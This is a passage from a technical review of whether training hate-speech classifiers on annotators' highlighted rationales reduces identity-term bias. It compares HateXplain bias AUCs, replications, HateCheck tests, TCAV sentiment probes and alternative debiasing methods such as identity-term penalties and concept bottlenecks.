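The second classifier is much more biased, but only its BPSN AUC is worse. Its Subgroup AUC is the same and its BNSP AUC is perfect. If training raises BNSP AUC and lowers BPSN AUC, the classifier may have started scoring everything about the group higher. BPSN AUC is therefore the best of the three for testing whether rationales stop a classifier from treating "gay" as evidence of toxicity. BNSP AUC is useful for detecting the opposite mistake, when a classifier overlooks abuse because of the group it targets.

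### One number for ten groups

HateXplain has ten target groups, so each score starts as ten separate AUCs. Mathew and colleagues combine them with a power mean, which they took from a public competition on toxicity classifiers run by Google's Conversation AI team:

$M = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = -5$

Here $m_s$ is the AUC for group *s* and *N* is the number of groups. The negative exponent gives low values much more influence than high ones, so good results for most groups do less to offset a poor result for one. If nine groups have an AUC of 0.85 and one has 0.60, the plain average is 0.825 but the power mean is 0.79.

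The disadvantage is that one group can produce most of a change in the power mean. If the weak group in this example improves from 0.60 to 0.70 and the other nine stay the same, the power mean rises by 0.04, about as large as the gains researchers have credited to rationales. Small groups also have noisy AUCs. A group needed only 100 posts to be on the list, so a group near that minimum would have around ten in the test set. With five toxic and five normal posts, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.15.

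### Scores on HateXplain

All the scores below are power means over the ten groups.

| Classifier | Trained on rationales | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| The same network | Yes | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 |
| BERT | No | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT-HateXplain | Yes | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| BERT with extra word-masking practice | No | 0.790 | 0.677 | 0.809 |
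| Rationale prediction, all marks hidden | Yes | 0.814 | 0.746 | 0.848 |
| Masked Rationale Prediction | Yes | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
| BERT (SRA with α = 0) | No | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.817 |
| SRA | Yes | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

The 2021 claim matches the BERT results. BERT-HateXplain scores higher than plain BERT on all three measures, although the BNSP difference is only 0.006. But Mathew and colleagues made the claim about their models in general, and it is false for their recurrent network. With rationales, that network's BPSN AUC, the score that best measures identity-term bias, fell from 0.662 to 0.636.

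Both the preprint and the published conference paper give a BPSN AUC of 0.636, so the fall is not a typing error that was later corrected. Eilertsen and colleagues print 0.691 in their table of these results. That is also the network's Subgroup AUC, so they may have copied the wrong number. Their table therefore shows an improvement in BPSN AUC where the original shows a decline.

Mathew and colleagues suggest that rationales reduce bias because they contain the names of groups. The opposite worry is that marking "gay people" as part of the reason would strengthen the link between "gay" and toxicity. They didn't test their suggestion, which they could have done, for example, by training one classifier with the group names left in the rationales and another with them removed.

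SRA separates toxic from normal posts about a group less well than plain BERT, with a Subgroup AUC of 0.714 against 0.762. The rationales can explain very little of this gap, because Eilertsen and colleagues' own BERT scored only 0.717 without them. Their new split of the data is a more likely cause, perhaps along with other differences in training. They acknowledge SRA's lower score and describe it as a trade-off for better explanations.

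The same problem affects their most positive finding. They report that SRA catches toxic posts aimed at identity groups much better than BERT-HateXplain, with a BNSP AUC of 0.835 against 0.763, and suggest that rationale supervision is the reason. But their BERT without rationales already scored 0.817. When they varied the weight on the rationale term, SRA scored 0.819 at the usual weight of 10, almost the same as without rationales. They don't explain why this differs from the 0.835 in their main results.

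### How much of the gain comes from rationales?

Masked Rationale Prediction has the best scores in the table, but some of its advantage over plain BERT could come from the extra training stage rather than the rationales. Kim and colleagues' control model, which was trained to predict hidden words in that stage instead, helps separate the two effects.

| Change | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|
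| From plain BERT to the control | +0.028 | −0.032 | +0.052 |
| From the control to Masked Rationale Prediction | +0.025 | +0.071 | +0.045 |
| Total | +0.053 | +0.039 | +0.097 |

About half of the gains in Subgroup and BNSP AUC appear without rationales, so rationales account for at most the other half. Extra training alone lowered BPSN AUC, but adding rationales raised it above the baseline.

The control's scores follow the pattern in the eight-post example, where BNSP AUC rises and BPSN AUC falls because every post about the group gets a higher score. Training to fill in hidden words may have taught the model which groups tend to appear in abusive posts. This would worsen identity-term bias and mean that the rationales helped more than a comparison with plain BERT suggests.

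That reading is based on single runs, and the first row of the table also mixes results from two research teams. The second row is more reliable because Kim and colleagues trained both models with the same settings.

Even the second row may not measure the value of the reasons, because rationale prediction also teaches the model about the labels. Only toxic posts have marked words, so a model that predicts the marks has to learn which posts are toxic, and the bias scores test this same distinction. The control's extra training gave it no information about the labels.

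A fairer control would shuffle the marks among the words of each toxic post. The model would still learn which posts have marks, but the marks would no longer show which words make a post toxic. If shuffled marks raised BPSN AUC as much as real ones, the gain would come from a second round of training on the labels, and annotators would not need to highlight anything.

Hiding half of the marks during training gave almost the same BPSN AUC as hiding all of them (0.748 against 0.746). Kim and colleagues argue that leaving some marks visible teaches the model to use context and so prevents biased predictions, but these scores offer little support for that.

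### Attempts to repeat the result

For a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022) retrained BERT-HateXplain with different weights on its attention loss. Their results are the most direct challenge to the 2021 claim.

| Weight λ | Accuracy | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.669 | 0.814 | 0.764 | 0.790 |
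| 1 | 0.686 | 0.788 | 0.705 | 0.799 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 0.765 | 0.707 | 0.788 |
| 100 | 0.689 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.792 |

At a weight of 0.001, the rationales barely affect the loss, so this is practically a label-only classifier. It has the best Subgroup and BPSN scores of the four. Increasing the weight to 100, the value Mathew and colleagues used, slightly improves accuracy but worsens both scores by about 0.05.

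Mehra and colleagues' results are not enough to conclude that rationales increase bias. They give one result per setting with no measure of chance variation, and the low accuracy at 0.001 suggests that this run may have been unusual. Comparing their results with the original 2021 paper is more informative. With the same weight of 100, they got a Subgroup AUC of 0.761, while the original paper reports 0.807. This difference of 0.046 is slightly larger than the entire gain of 0.045 that the original paper reports for rationales.

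Label-only models vary just as much. The two BERT models trained without rationales in the table of HateXplain scores come from different teams and differ by 0.045 on Subgroup AUC and 0.060 on BNSP AUC. Comparing one team's rationale-trained classifier with another team's baseline therefore gives almost no evidence about the effect of rationales. The next table includes only comparisons in which the same team reports both scores.

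| Comparison | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-HateXplain against BERT | +0.045 | +0.036 | +0.006 |
| Recurrent network, with and without rationales | +0.038 | −0.026 | +0.006 |
| Masked Rationale Prediction against its control | +0.025 | +0.071 | +0.045 |
| BERT-HateXplain retrained, λ = 100 against 0.001 | −0.053 | −0.051 | +0.002 |
| SRA, α = 10 against 0 | −0.005 | +0.004 | +0.002 |
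| SMRA against BERTimbau, in Portuguese | −0.008 | −0.003 | −0.017 |

BPSN AUC rises in three of the six comparisons and falls in the other three. The SRA row is the most reliable measurement because Eilertsen and colleagues averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.004 at α = 10. They found almost no effect, but SRA supervises only one attention head, so it may be a weak way of using rationales.

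Masked Rationale Prediction has the largest gain in BPSN AUC, perhaps because its first stage also trains the model on the unmarked words in harmless posts. If the gain holds up in repeated runs, training a classifier on which words don't matter in harmless posts may be more useful than training it on which words matter in toxic posts. The former would require no extra annotation.

### Does it matter which words annotators marked?

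Mehra and colleagues also changed the attention target, counting only the words that all annotators had marked in one version and every word that any annotator had marked in another. In another experiment, they hid the names of targeted groups during training. All four results below use a weight of 100.

| Training | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the marks | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.792 |
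| Words marked by anyone | 0.794 | 0.722 | 0.788 |
| Words marked by everyone | 0.796 | 0.741 | 0.796 |
| Group names hidden | 0.730 | 0.703 | 0.803 |

Requiring all annotators to agree on a term makes an identity term more likely to drop out of the target. If marking group names does harm, this stricter rule should reduce bias, and its BPSN AUC is higher than that of the looser rule (0.741 against 0.722). This result fits the worry about marking "gay people" better than it fits the suggestion by Mathew and colleagues that group names in rationales help.

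But the looser rule also beat averaging the marks, which the same explanation would not predict. At a weight of 1, the stricter rule scored 0.691, while averaging the marks scored 0.705. The differences between rules are no larger than the differences between teams running the same method, so they may all be due to chance.

Hiding group names prevents a classifier from learning to associate those names with toxicity, but it lowered the Subgroup and BPSN scores and raised only BNSP. Mehra and colleagues describe the experiment as successful in their summary, but they also offer a good explanation for why it failed. "We must get rid of them" is hateful when said about a group of people but harmless when said about mosquitoes. A classifier that can't see who "them" refers to may learn that the phrase itself is toxic, and then flag harmless posts that contain it.

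### Results in Portuguese

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* reports bias scores for SMRA, the version of SRA that uses words marked for moral categories. With rationales, BERTimbau's Subgroup score fell from 0.938 to 0.930, its BPSN score from 0.972 to 0.969, and its BNSP score from 0.937 to 0.920. The paper calls fairness stable, which is reasonable for changes this small on a test set of 700 comments, but the scores show no improvement.

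There was also little bias for the rationales to remove. BERTimbau's BPSN AUC was already slightly higher than its AUC on all comments (0.965), so harmless comments that mentioned a group were not especially hard for it to classify. SMRA's very low weight on the rationale term would also have limited any effect.

Multilingual BERT's BPSN AUC fell from 0.523 to 0.453, but this means very little because the model performed barely above chance on the task itself.

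SRA's results on Portuguese comments are less reassuring. Subgroup AUC was about 0.90 without rationales and highest, at about 0.92, with the smallest rationale weight tried, but it fell to 0.88 at a weight of 10 and 0.85 at a weight of 100. Stronger supervision made the highlighted words match the human marks more closely but made the classifier worse at separating offensive from harmless comments about the same group. Eilertsen and colleagues nevertheless describe fairness as relatively stable across rationale weights.

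### Which posts count as being about a group?

The HateXplain tests sort posts by the target groups that annotators chose, so a post about a group doesn't have to contain the group's name. This helps find abuse that doesn't name its victims, but it makes the tests less suited to measuring how identity terms affect a classifier's output.

An annotator asked whom a post targets might well answer "none" for "I am a gay person, ask me anything", because it targets nobody. It would then count as a background post, and a high toxicity score for it would not lower the BPSN AUC for gay people. Mathew and colleagues write in one place that workers chose the communities mentioned in a post, and in another that workers chose the groups that the hateful or offensive speech targeted, so their description of the task allows either answer.

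The Portuguese SMRA test uses lists of words instead, so it is closer to a test of identity terms. But the lists mix slurs for gay men and lesbians with neutral words such as "woman" and "Catholic", and under politics they include the politicians Bolsonaro and Lula. A slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity, so combining slurs with neutral terms makes it hard to tell justified predictions from biased ones.

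The imbalance between Gab and Twitter could also distort the bias scores. About 73% of the dataset's toxic posts come from Gab, and 74% of its normal posts come from Twitter. A classifier that gave all Gab posts one score and all tweets a lower one would have an AUC of about 0.74 over the whole dataset, counting ties as half. If the same shares held for each group, it would also get 0.74 on all three bias scores, which is better than plain BERT's BPSN AUC of 0.709. A classifier could therefore improve its bias scores by getting better at recognising Gab posts from their style, without treating any identity term differently.

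The averages also hide large differences between groups. Mathew and colleagues' best model had a Subgroup AUC of about 0.7 for posts about Asian people, compared with a combined score of about 0.8. Their models tended to give too many false positives for posts about Hispanic people, although this was less of a problem for BERT-HateXplain than for the others. Kim and colleagues report that their rationale-trained models had more even scores across the ten groups than the other models. Neither team gave the number of test posts for each group, which makes it harder to judge how much of this is due to chance.

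### Are the explanations equally good for every group?

A classifier could treat all groups alike in its labels and still give worse explanations for some of them. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measure this on HateXplain. For each target group, they calculate how well the classifier's important words match the human rationales, using the average AUPRC. Their score is the gap between the best group and the worst:

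$\text{gap} = \max_{g, g'} |\mu_g - \mu_{g'}|$

If the average were 0.80 for posts about Muslims, 0.65 for posts about women, and between those values for posts about every other group, the gap would be 0.15.

To reduce it, they added two parts to RoBERTa. One predicts which words annotators marked. The other, called an adversary, tries to guess the target group from the vector that the classifier uses for its label, while the rest of the network learns to make that guess fail. The full loss is

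$L = L_{\text{label}} + 0.5\, L_{\text{adv}} + 0.2\, L_{\text{rat}}$

with the direction of the adversary's training signal reversed before it reaches the rest of the network. Talukdar and colleagues report that the result matched human rationales better and had a much smaller gap between groups, whether they measured word importance with Integrated Gradients or with SHAP. A stronger adversary generally made the gap smaller but cost some macro F1.

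They also conclude that making predictions fairer does not by itself make explanations equally good for all groups. Moderators who rely on highlighted words could therefore get poorer help with abuse against some groups, even if the labels were equally accurate for all of them.

Several details make the improvement hard to interpret. Accuracy was 8.9 percentage points higher than BERT's, far more than any other rationale method has gained on this dataset, but the model differs from BERT in its base model as well as in both added parts. The fairness analysis uses 27,566 rows, although HateXplain has only about 11,400 hateful and offensive posts with a majority label, so each post must appear more than twice on average. Most of the rows must also come from posts that the classifier saw in training. Repeated posts make differences between groups look more statistically certain than they are.

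The analysis covers eight groups and leaves out Asian and Hispanic people, the two groups that Mathew and colleagues singled out for poor results. The largest gap among all ten groups could therefore be wider than the largest gap among the eight.

The adversary also conflicts with the definition of hate speech, because a classifier that has lost all information about the target can no longer tell hate speech from other insults. Talukdar and colleagues argue more generally that when group membership is correlated with features useful for the task, removing information about the group can also remove some of those features.

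### Swapping one group for another

A more direct test of identity-term bias is to replace the name of one group with another and see whether the score changes. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) states that changing the sensitive attribute in a sentence should not affect its classification. If a classifier gave "I am a gay person, ask me anything" a score of 0.60 and "I am a straight person, ask me anything" a score of 0.10, the difference of 0.50 would come from the group name, because the sentences are otherwise identical. This test doesn't require anyone to decide which posts are about a group, and a classifier couldn't do better on it by recognising Gab's style.

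Mathew and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Eilertsen and colleagues don't report a swap test. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since a set of template sentences would take little work and all three teams already had a label-only model for comparison. The closest thing to such a test is a reclaimed slur that SRA correctly classified as normal, but this is one example with no swapped version.

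The swap test would be especially useful for comparing human rationales with a simpler kind of supervision. *ER-Test* (2022) describes hate-speech research in which people write a single list of group names and train the classifier to ignore them in every post. This discourages the classifier from ever using "gay" as evidence, whereas HateXplain's rationales discourage it in some posts and encourage it in others, depending on what the annotators marked. The list should therefore do better on swapped harmless sentences, and rationales should do better only where the target helps determine whether a post is hateful.

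Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the score. "Go back to Africa" is a racist taunt when said to a Black person but has a different meaning when said to a white tourist. Many stereotypes also apply to only one group, so replacing its name can turn an insult into nonsense. Plain harmless sentences avoid most of these problems, and they are also where identity-term bias leads a classifier to silence the people it is supposed to protect.

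## Does it reduce reliance on slurs and other surface cues?

Training on rationales should weaken the cues that annotators ignore and strengthen the ones they mark. HateXplain's workers left about three-quarters of a typical toxic post unmarked, so attention supervision should discourage a classifier from using incidental features, such as a phrase common on Gab. But workers frequently mark slurs, because a slur is often a good reason for the label. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards slurs, which it would probably have relied on anyway.

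Classifiers trained only on labels rely on slurs and other hate-related keywords. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites findings that transformers often focus their attention on a narrow set of these words, and that their performance can drop sharply on data from a new source.

### What word-list sampling does to a classifier

Mathew and colleagues used word lists to find posts for HateXplain, which affects the mix of posts a classifier is trained on. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used a random sample of Gab posts. About 8% of their training posts were hateful, compared with 47% of the Gab posts in HateXplain. The two teams defined hate speech differently, so word lists may not explain the whole gap.

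HateXplain's posts were collected by searching for words on a list, so its training and test sets both contain few hateful posts without a listed word. A classifier that labels every post with a particular slur as hateful can therefore score well on HateXplain and fail elsewhere. One advantage of this sampling is that the normal posts came from the same searches, so a classifier can learn from the labels alone that some listed words also appear in harmless posts.

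Annotators' marks direct the classifier's attention to a few words. At least one of the three words they marked most often appears in 30% of hateful posts. If every annotator marks only the slur in a 23-word hateful post, HateXplain's method gives the slur 87% of the target attention at a temperature of 0.2. In a normal post of the same length, the same slur gets 1/23, or 4%. To match both targets, the classifier must already be able to distinguish the hateful post from the normal one, and the marks don't show how to do that.

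Masked Rationale Prediction and SRA don't solve this, because neither method identifies the words that make a post harmless.

### HateCheck's functional tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test posts that each check one ability, such as understanding negation. They chose the abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Many of the harmless posts are close copies of hateful ones, so a classifier can't get both right by looking for keywords. Five annotators checked each post, and their agreement (kappa 0.93) was far higher than in HateXplain.

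They tested four label-only classifiers: BERT trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, BERT trained on a larger set of tweets by Founta and colleagues, Perspective, and the commercial product SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of posts each classifier flagged as hateful, converted from its accuracy.

| Test posts | Hateful? | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
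| Slur used as an insult | Yes | 60 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
| Reclaimed slur | No | 60 | 67 | 72 | 81 |
| "[group] are scum" | Yes | 91 | 81 | 99 | 10 |
| Reply that quotes hate to condemn it | No | 73 | 67 | 84 | 20 |
| "I think that [group] should all be killed" | Yes | 86 | 76 | 98 | 2 |
| "No [group] deserves to die" | No | 87 | 88 | 96 | 4 |
| "[group] belong in a zoo" | Yes | 71 | 61 | 85 | 0 |
| "I live with two [group]" | No | 79 | 41 | 16 | 0 |

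SiftNinja caught only 9% of all the hateful posts, so its good results on harmless ones mean little.

Swear words caused less trouble. Both BERT models and Perspective flagged at most 2% of harmless posts that contained swearing, but at least 73% of hateful ones. The swearing may not explain this difference, though, because the hateful posts also named a group, while harmless ones, such as a complaint about being stuck somewhere, did not. Naming a group was often enough to trigger the first BERT, which flagged 79% of neutral sentences that mentioned one.

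There appears to be no published HateCheck result for a classifier trained on marked words. We therefore have to infer what rationales could do for these cases, mostly from how the training works and partly from a few examples.

### Reclaimed slurs

All four classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. This comparison is rough because the two sets of posts may contain different slurs, but the results for individual words are clearer. The BERT trained on Davidson and colleagues' data did not flag 17 of 19 posts with a reclaimed slur for Black people or any of the 15 with a sexist insult, but it flagged all 47 posts with slurs for gay people. Its output seems to depend on which word a post contains, and very little on context.

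Annotators mark words only in toxic posts, so their marks are unlikely to correct a classifier's reliance on slurs. SRA put 99% of its attention on a reclaimed slur in a harmless post, and it probably learned to do so from toxic posts, where annotators had marked such words. It still classified the post correctly, but Eilertsen and colleagues don't report whether the same model also did so without supervision.

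HateXplain has highlights only for posts labelled hateful or offensive. Annotators could mark what makes a post harmless, such as "my" in "That's my [slur] right there!". Zaidan and colleagues did something similar with film reviews, collecting highlighted phrases from both favourable and unfavourable ones.

### Quoted and negated insults

The reply "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" quotes a complete hateful sentence. If that sentence appeared alone, an annotator would probably mark "are scum". The full reply is harmless, so it has no marks. Rationales therefore teach the classifier that "are scum" is a reason for the hateful label, which the BERT models already handle well. They don't teach it how "statements like" and "hurtful" change the meaning.

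Masked Rationale Prediction might indirectly teach a model to distinguish an insult from a reply that condemns it, since it trains the model to predict that "scum" is not marked as a rationale in such a reply. This would require enough correctly labelled replies in the training data, and annotators sometimes mislabel them too.

Attention is a poor tool for handling negation. An attention weight can't be negative, so attention on "no" in "No [group] deserves to die" can't show that the word reverses the meaning. Annotators' marks could even do harm, because a careful annotator may mark "not" in "[group] lives do not matter", where it is part of what makes the sentence hateful. If the classifier learns from such marks that negation is evidence of hate, it will do worse on harmless sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die".

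Larger language models have improved on negation but not on quotation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three prompted models with no hate-speech training on HateCheck and averaged their error rates over several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 misclassified 37% of negated insults and Flan-T5 22%, compared with about 88% for the BERT models. On replies that quote hate, the error rates were 94% for Llama-3, 85% for Flan-T5 and 77% for Mistral, all higher than BERT's. Newer models may do better.

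### Hate without a slur

Having annotators mark the hateful words helps most with a sentence such as "[group] belong in a zoo", which contains no slur. A label indicates only that the sentence is hateful, while a mark on "belong in a zoo" identifies the words that make it so. The mark doesn't explain the implied comparison with animals, so the classifier still has to infer it from what it has already learned about language.

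The BERT models and Perspective caught a larger share of implicitly hateful posts than of posts with slurs. But the BERT model trained on Davidson and colleagues' data flagged 79% of neutral sentences about a group, compared with 71% of the implicitly hateful posts, so it may have been reacting to the group's name. If training on rationales made such a classifier less sensitive to identity terms, it could miss more implicit hate unless it also learned to recognize what the rest of the sentence implied.

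Eilertsen and colleagues claim that SRA is better at detecting subtle hate, but they support this with examples, not scores on a set of implicit posts. One example is a Portuguese post that accuses foreigners of coming only to make trouble and tells them to go home. The largest attention weights they report are on the Portuguese words for "these" (0.126), "should" (0.112) and "just" (0.111). They interpret these weights as a sign that the model recognises an argument for exclusion, which is hard to accept because the words are just as common in harmless sentences. In their English example about refugees and foxes, SRA still misclassified the text.

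Mehra and colleagues describe an earlier study of film subtitles that included BERT models first trained on HateXplain. The study's best BERT model missed sarcastic hate speech that lacked the usual hate words and wrongly labeled "Black power" as hate speech. It is unclear from their summary whether that model was one of those trained on HateXplain, or whether those models used its rationales.

Other researchers use reasons that don't have to appear in the post. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) describes IMPCON, in which people write out what a post implies. Training then moves the vectors of the post and the written statement closer together. For the zoo example, the statement might be "[group] are animals". A later method, SharedCon, groups posts with the same label by their shared meaning, without written statements.

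*HARE* (2023) trains classifiers on explanations written by a language model and tests them on the Social Bias Frames and Implicit Hate datasets. Both contain explicit as well as implicit hate, so an overall score on either can't show how well a classifier handles posts without slurs.

Training on rationales could also have a real benefit that HateXplain scores don't show. *ER-Test* evaluated this kind of training on two text-classification tasks and six datasets. It found little effect on test examples from the same source as the training data, but large gains on some unfamiliar data. However, its hate-speech tests used rationales made from word lists, not from words that annotators marked in each post.

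### How a toxicity classifier uses sentiment

Negative sentiment is another surface cue. It often accompanies abuse, but "Muslims are grieving" is negative without being abusive, and "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult that contains a positive word. Both examples come from *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether a classifier uses sentiment in the same way for every group.

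Their classifier was a publicly available version of RoBERTa, trained on more than 1.8 million forum comments to score toxicity and several subtypes, such as insults and threats. They used concept activation vectors, a way to test what a finished model has learned. A concept bottleneck, by contrast, makes named concepts part of the prediction. The test has four steps:

1. Choose 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and put them into a template such as "They are terrible".
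2. Run these sentences through the classifier, pick 50 at random and average the vectors from which it computes its scores. The average, *v*, is one concept activation vector. Repeat this 100 times for each level.
3. Take 1,000 random tweets. For each tweet *x*, calculate whether moving its vector $r_x$ slightly in the direction of *v* would raise the classifier's score *h* for a class such as "toxic".
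4. Calculate the share of tweets whose score would rise.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$S(x) = \nabla h(r_x) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of tweets with } S(x) > 0}{1{,}000}$

where $\nabla h$ is the gradient of the score. A TCAV score of 0.87 means that moving towards the concept would make 87% of the tweets look more toxic. Each concept has 100 vectors and therefore 100 TCAV scores. The table shows their averages, with profane words and random tweets as controls.

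| Class | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive | Profane word | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Insult | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |

The classifier behaved as hoped with "they", but problems appeared when Nejadgholi and colleagues replaced that word with the seven groups from HateCheck. For women, the pattern for toxicity and insults stayed about the same. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the scores stayed high even when the adjective was very positive, so "Black people are wonderful" pushed a comment towards the toxic label. For disabled people, the classifier did not react even to very negative adjectives.

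The TCAV score counts how many tweets would look more toxic but doesn't measure the size of the increase, so Nejadgholi and colleagues also added the template sentences to real tweets. Very negative sentences raised the toxicity probability by 0.22 on average and negative ones by 0.12, which agrees with the scores in the table. A vector for "Black people are wonderful" also mixes the group with the sentiment, but the same adjectives after "these people" gave the expected pattern, so the difference must come from the group's name. The researchers tried only one sentence structure and one classifier.

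That classifier's developers had already trained it to reduce identity-term bias, and it did well on a competition measure that includes the bias AUCs. A classifier can therefore have good AUCs and still treat praise of a group as a sign of toxicity. The test needs no labelled posts, and running it on BERT-HateXplain or SRA would show whether rationales make a classifier use what a post says about a group.

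### Fixes that need no rationales

Several methods try to reduce reliance on particular words without asking annotators for reasons. The simplest is to balance the data. Dixon and colleagues added Wikipedia passages that they assumed were harmless, which cut their measure of bias by about 29%. They labelled 1,000 of the added passages to check this assumption, and 99.5% were harmless.

The same approach could work for the hard cases above. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training posts with reclaimed slurs, negated hate and replies that condemn hate. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) trained on some of HateCheck's posts. With Davidson and colleagues' data, the results differed significantly from those of ordinary training when individual tests were held out, but not when whole classes of tests were held out. Extra examples may therefore help a classifier with the cases they cover but not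 much with unfamiliar ones.

Kennedy and colleagues changed the loss instead. They listed 25 identity terms and penalised the classifier for giving them importance:

$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in \text{list}} \phi(w)^2, \qquad \phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x) - s(x \text{ without } w)\right]$

Here *s* is the classifier's score for hate, and $\phi(w)$ is how far that score falls when the word *w* is hidden, averaged over many versions of the post in which a language model has replaced the words near *w*. The penalty is large if hiding "Muslim" lowers the score whatever the neighbouring words are, and smaller if the word matters only in combination with an insult. Unlike attention supervision, this method acts on the classifier's output, so training can't reduce the penalty just by adjusting one attention head.

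They trained on the random sample of Gab posts and tested for false alarms on 12,500 presumably harmless *New York Times* articles containing the listed terms. The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Version of BERT | F1 on Gab posts (%) | Accuracy on news articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67.9 (3.1) | 77.8 (4.8) |
| Listed terms removed from all posts | 63.4 (3.1) | 89.8 (3.8) |
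| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 (1.3) | 83.2 (5.0) |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 (2.5) | 90.1 (2.6) |

With the stronger penalty, the share of articles wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 10%, far more than chance variation between runs would explain. F1 fell by about one point, which could be chance. Removing the terms prevented nearly as many false alarms but lowered F1 more, because the classifier no longer had the words that showed whom a post was about.

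The penalty did not make the classifier less reliant on slurs. A slur for Black people was the most important word before and after training with the penalty. In the same ranking, "muslim" fell 1,855 places, and words such as "infection" and "poisoned" rose. Adding slurs to the list of penalized words would be risky, since a slur is usually evidence of hate.

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues avoid lists in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022). They measure how widely each word spreads its attention over the post:

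$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that word *i* pays to word *j*. In a five-word post, this entropy is 0 if a word attends only to itself and log 5, or about 1.61, if it attends to all five words equally. Training rewards high entropy in every layer, so that the vector for a slur or a group name has to take in more of its context. This could in principle help with reclaimed slurs, although wider attention doesn't guarantee that the model understands what it takes in.

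Rationale training does the opposite, concentrating attention on a few marked words. In a 23-word post with five marked words, SRA's ideal attention has an entropy of 1.61, compared with 3.14 for perfectly even attention. The two methods could still be combined, because SRA trains only the attention from BERT's start marker in one head.

Masking group names has the weakest results. When Mehra and colleagues masked them, bias scores worsened more at a rationale weight of 1 than at 100. At a weight of 1, Subgroup AUC fell from 0.788 to 0.675 and BPSN AUC from 0.705 to 0.655. Kennedy and colleagues removed identity terms from both training and test posts, but Mehra and colleagues masked them only in training, so their test posts contained names that were absent from the classifier's hate-speech training.

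Mehra and colleagues used rationales in every version they tested, so we can't tell from their results whether masking works better than rationales. No published study appears to compare balancing, Kennedy's penalty or entropy regularisation with rationales on the same data. Talukdar and colleagues come closest, with an experiment on HateXplain that separates the effect of rationales from that of an adversary that hides the target group. But they mainly ask whether explanations are equally good for every group, not whether the classifier depends less on slurs.

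A direct comparison would take little new work, because HateXplain already has annotators' marks, Kennedy and colleagues' penalty needs only a word list, and HateCheck could test both. The comparison is worthwhile because the two methods require different amounts of labor. Kennedy and colleagues more than halved false alarms on news articles with a list of 25 words, while HateXplain needed two or three people to mark each of 11,415 posts.

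## Can a classifier decide through named concepts, and is it fairer?

A classifier whose attention is trained to match human marks can learn the marks with one part of its network and predict the label with another. A concept bottleneck prevents this by scoring a post on named concepts, such as "insult" or "threat", and computing the label only from those scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, adapted this older idea to modern neural networks and tested it on knee x-rays and photographs of birds.

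### From text to concepts to a label

Koh and colleagues split the classifier into two functions. One, *g*, turns the input *x* into a set of concept scores. The other, *f*, turns the scores into a label:

$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$

Since *f* never receives the post, the words can affect the label only through the scores. Training requires concept labels as well as final labels, so annotators would have to record whether each post contains an insult, a threat and so on. Once trained, the classifier needs only the text as input.

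Take the reply "Calling [group] people vermin is disgusting", which condemns an insult, and an invented classifier with three concepts. It reacts to "vermin" and wrongly gives the reply a high score for dehumanisation. It computes the probability of hate speech as

$P(\text{hateful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.5\,c_{\text{insult}} + 3\,c_{\text{threat}} + 4\,c_{\text{dehumanisation}} - 3$

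| | Weight | Score | Score × weight | Corrected score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Threat | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dehumanisation | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −3 | | −3 |
| Total *z* | | | 1.8 | | −1.8 |
| Probability of hate speech | | | 0.86 | | 0.14 |

A moderator can see that most of the total comes from the dehumanisation score, and that this score is wrong because the writer is objecting to the word. Setting the score to 0 lowers the probability from 0.86 to 0.14. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. SRA has no real equivalent, because correcting its highlighted words would change only one of BERT's 144 attention heads.

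Interventions work only if each score measures the concept it is named for. Koh and colleagues propose checking the scores against human concept labels on examples not used in training. They add that a classifier relying on spurious cues can still pass this check if the test examples contain the same cues.

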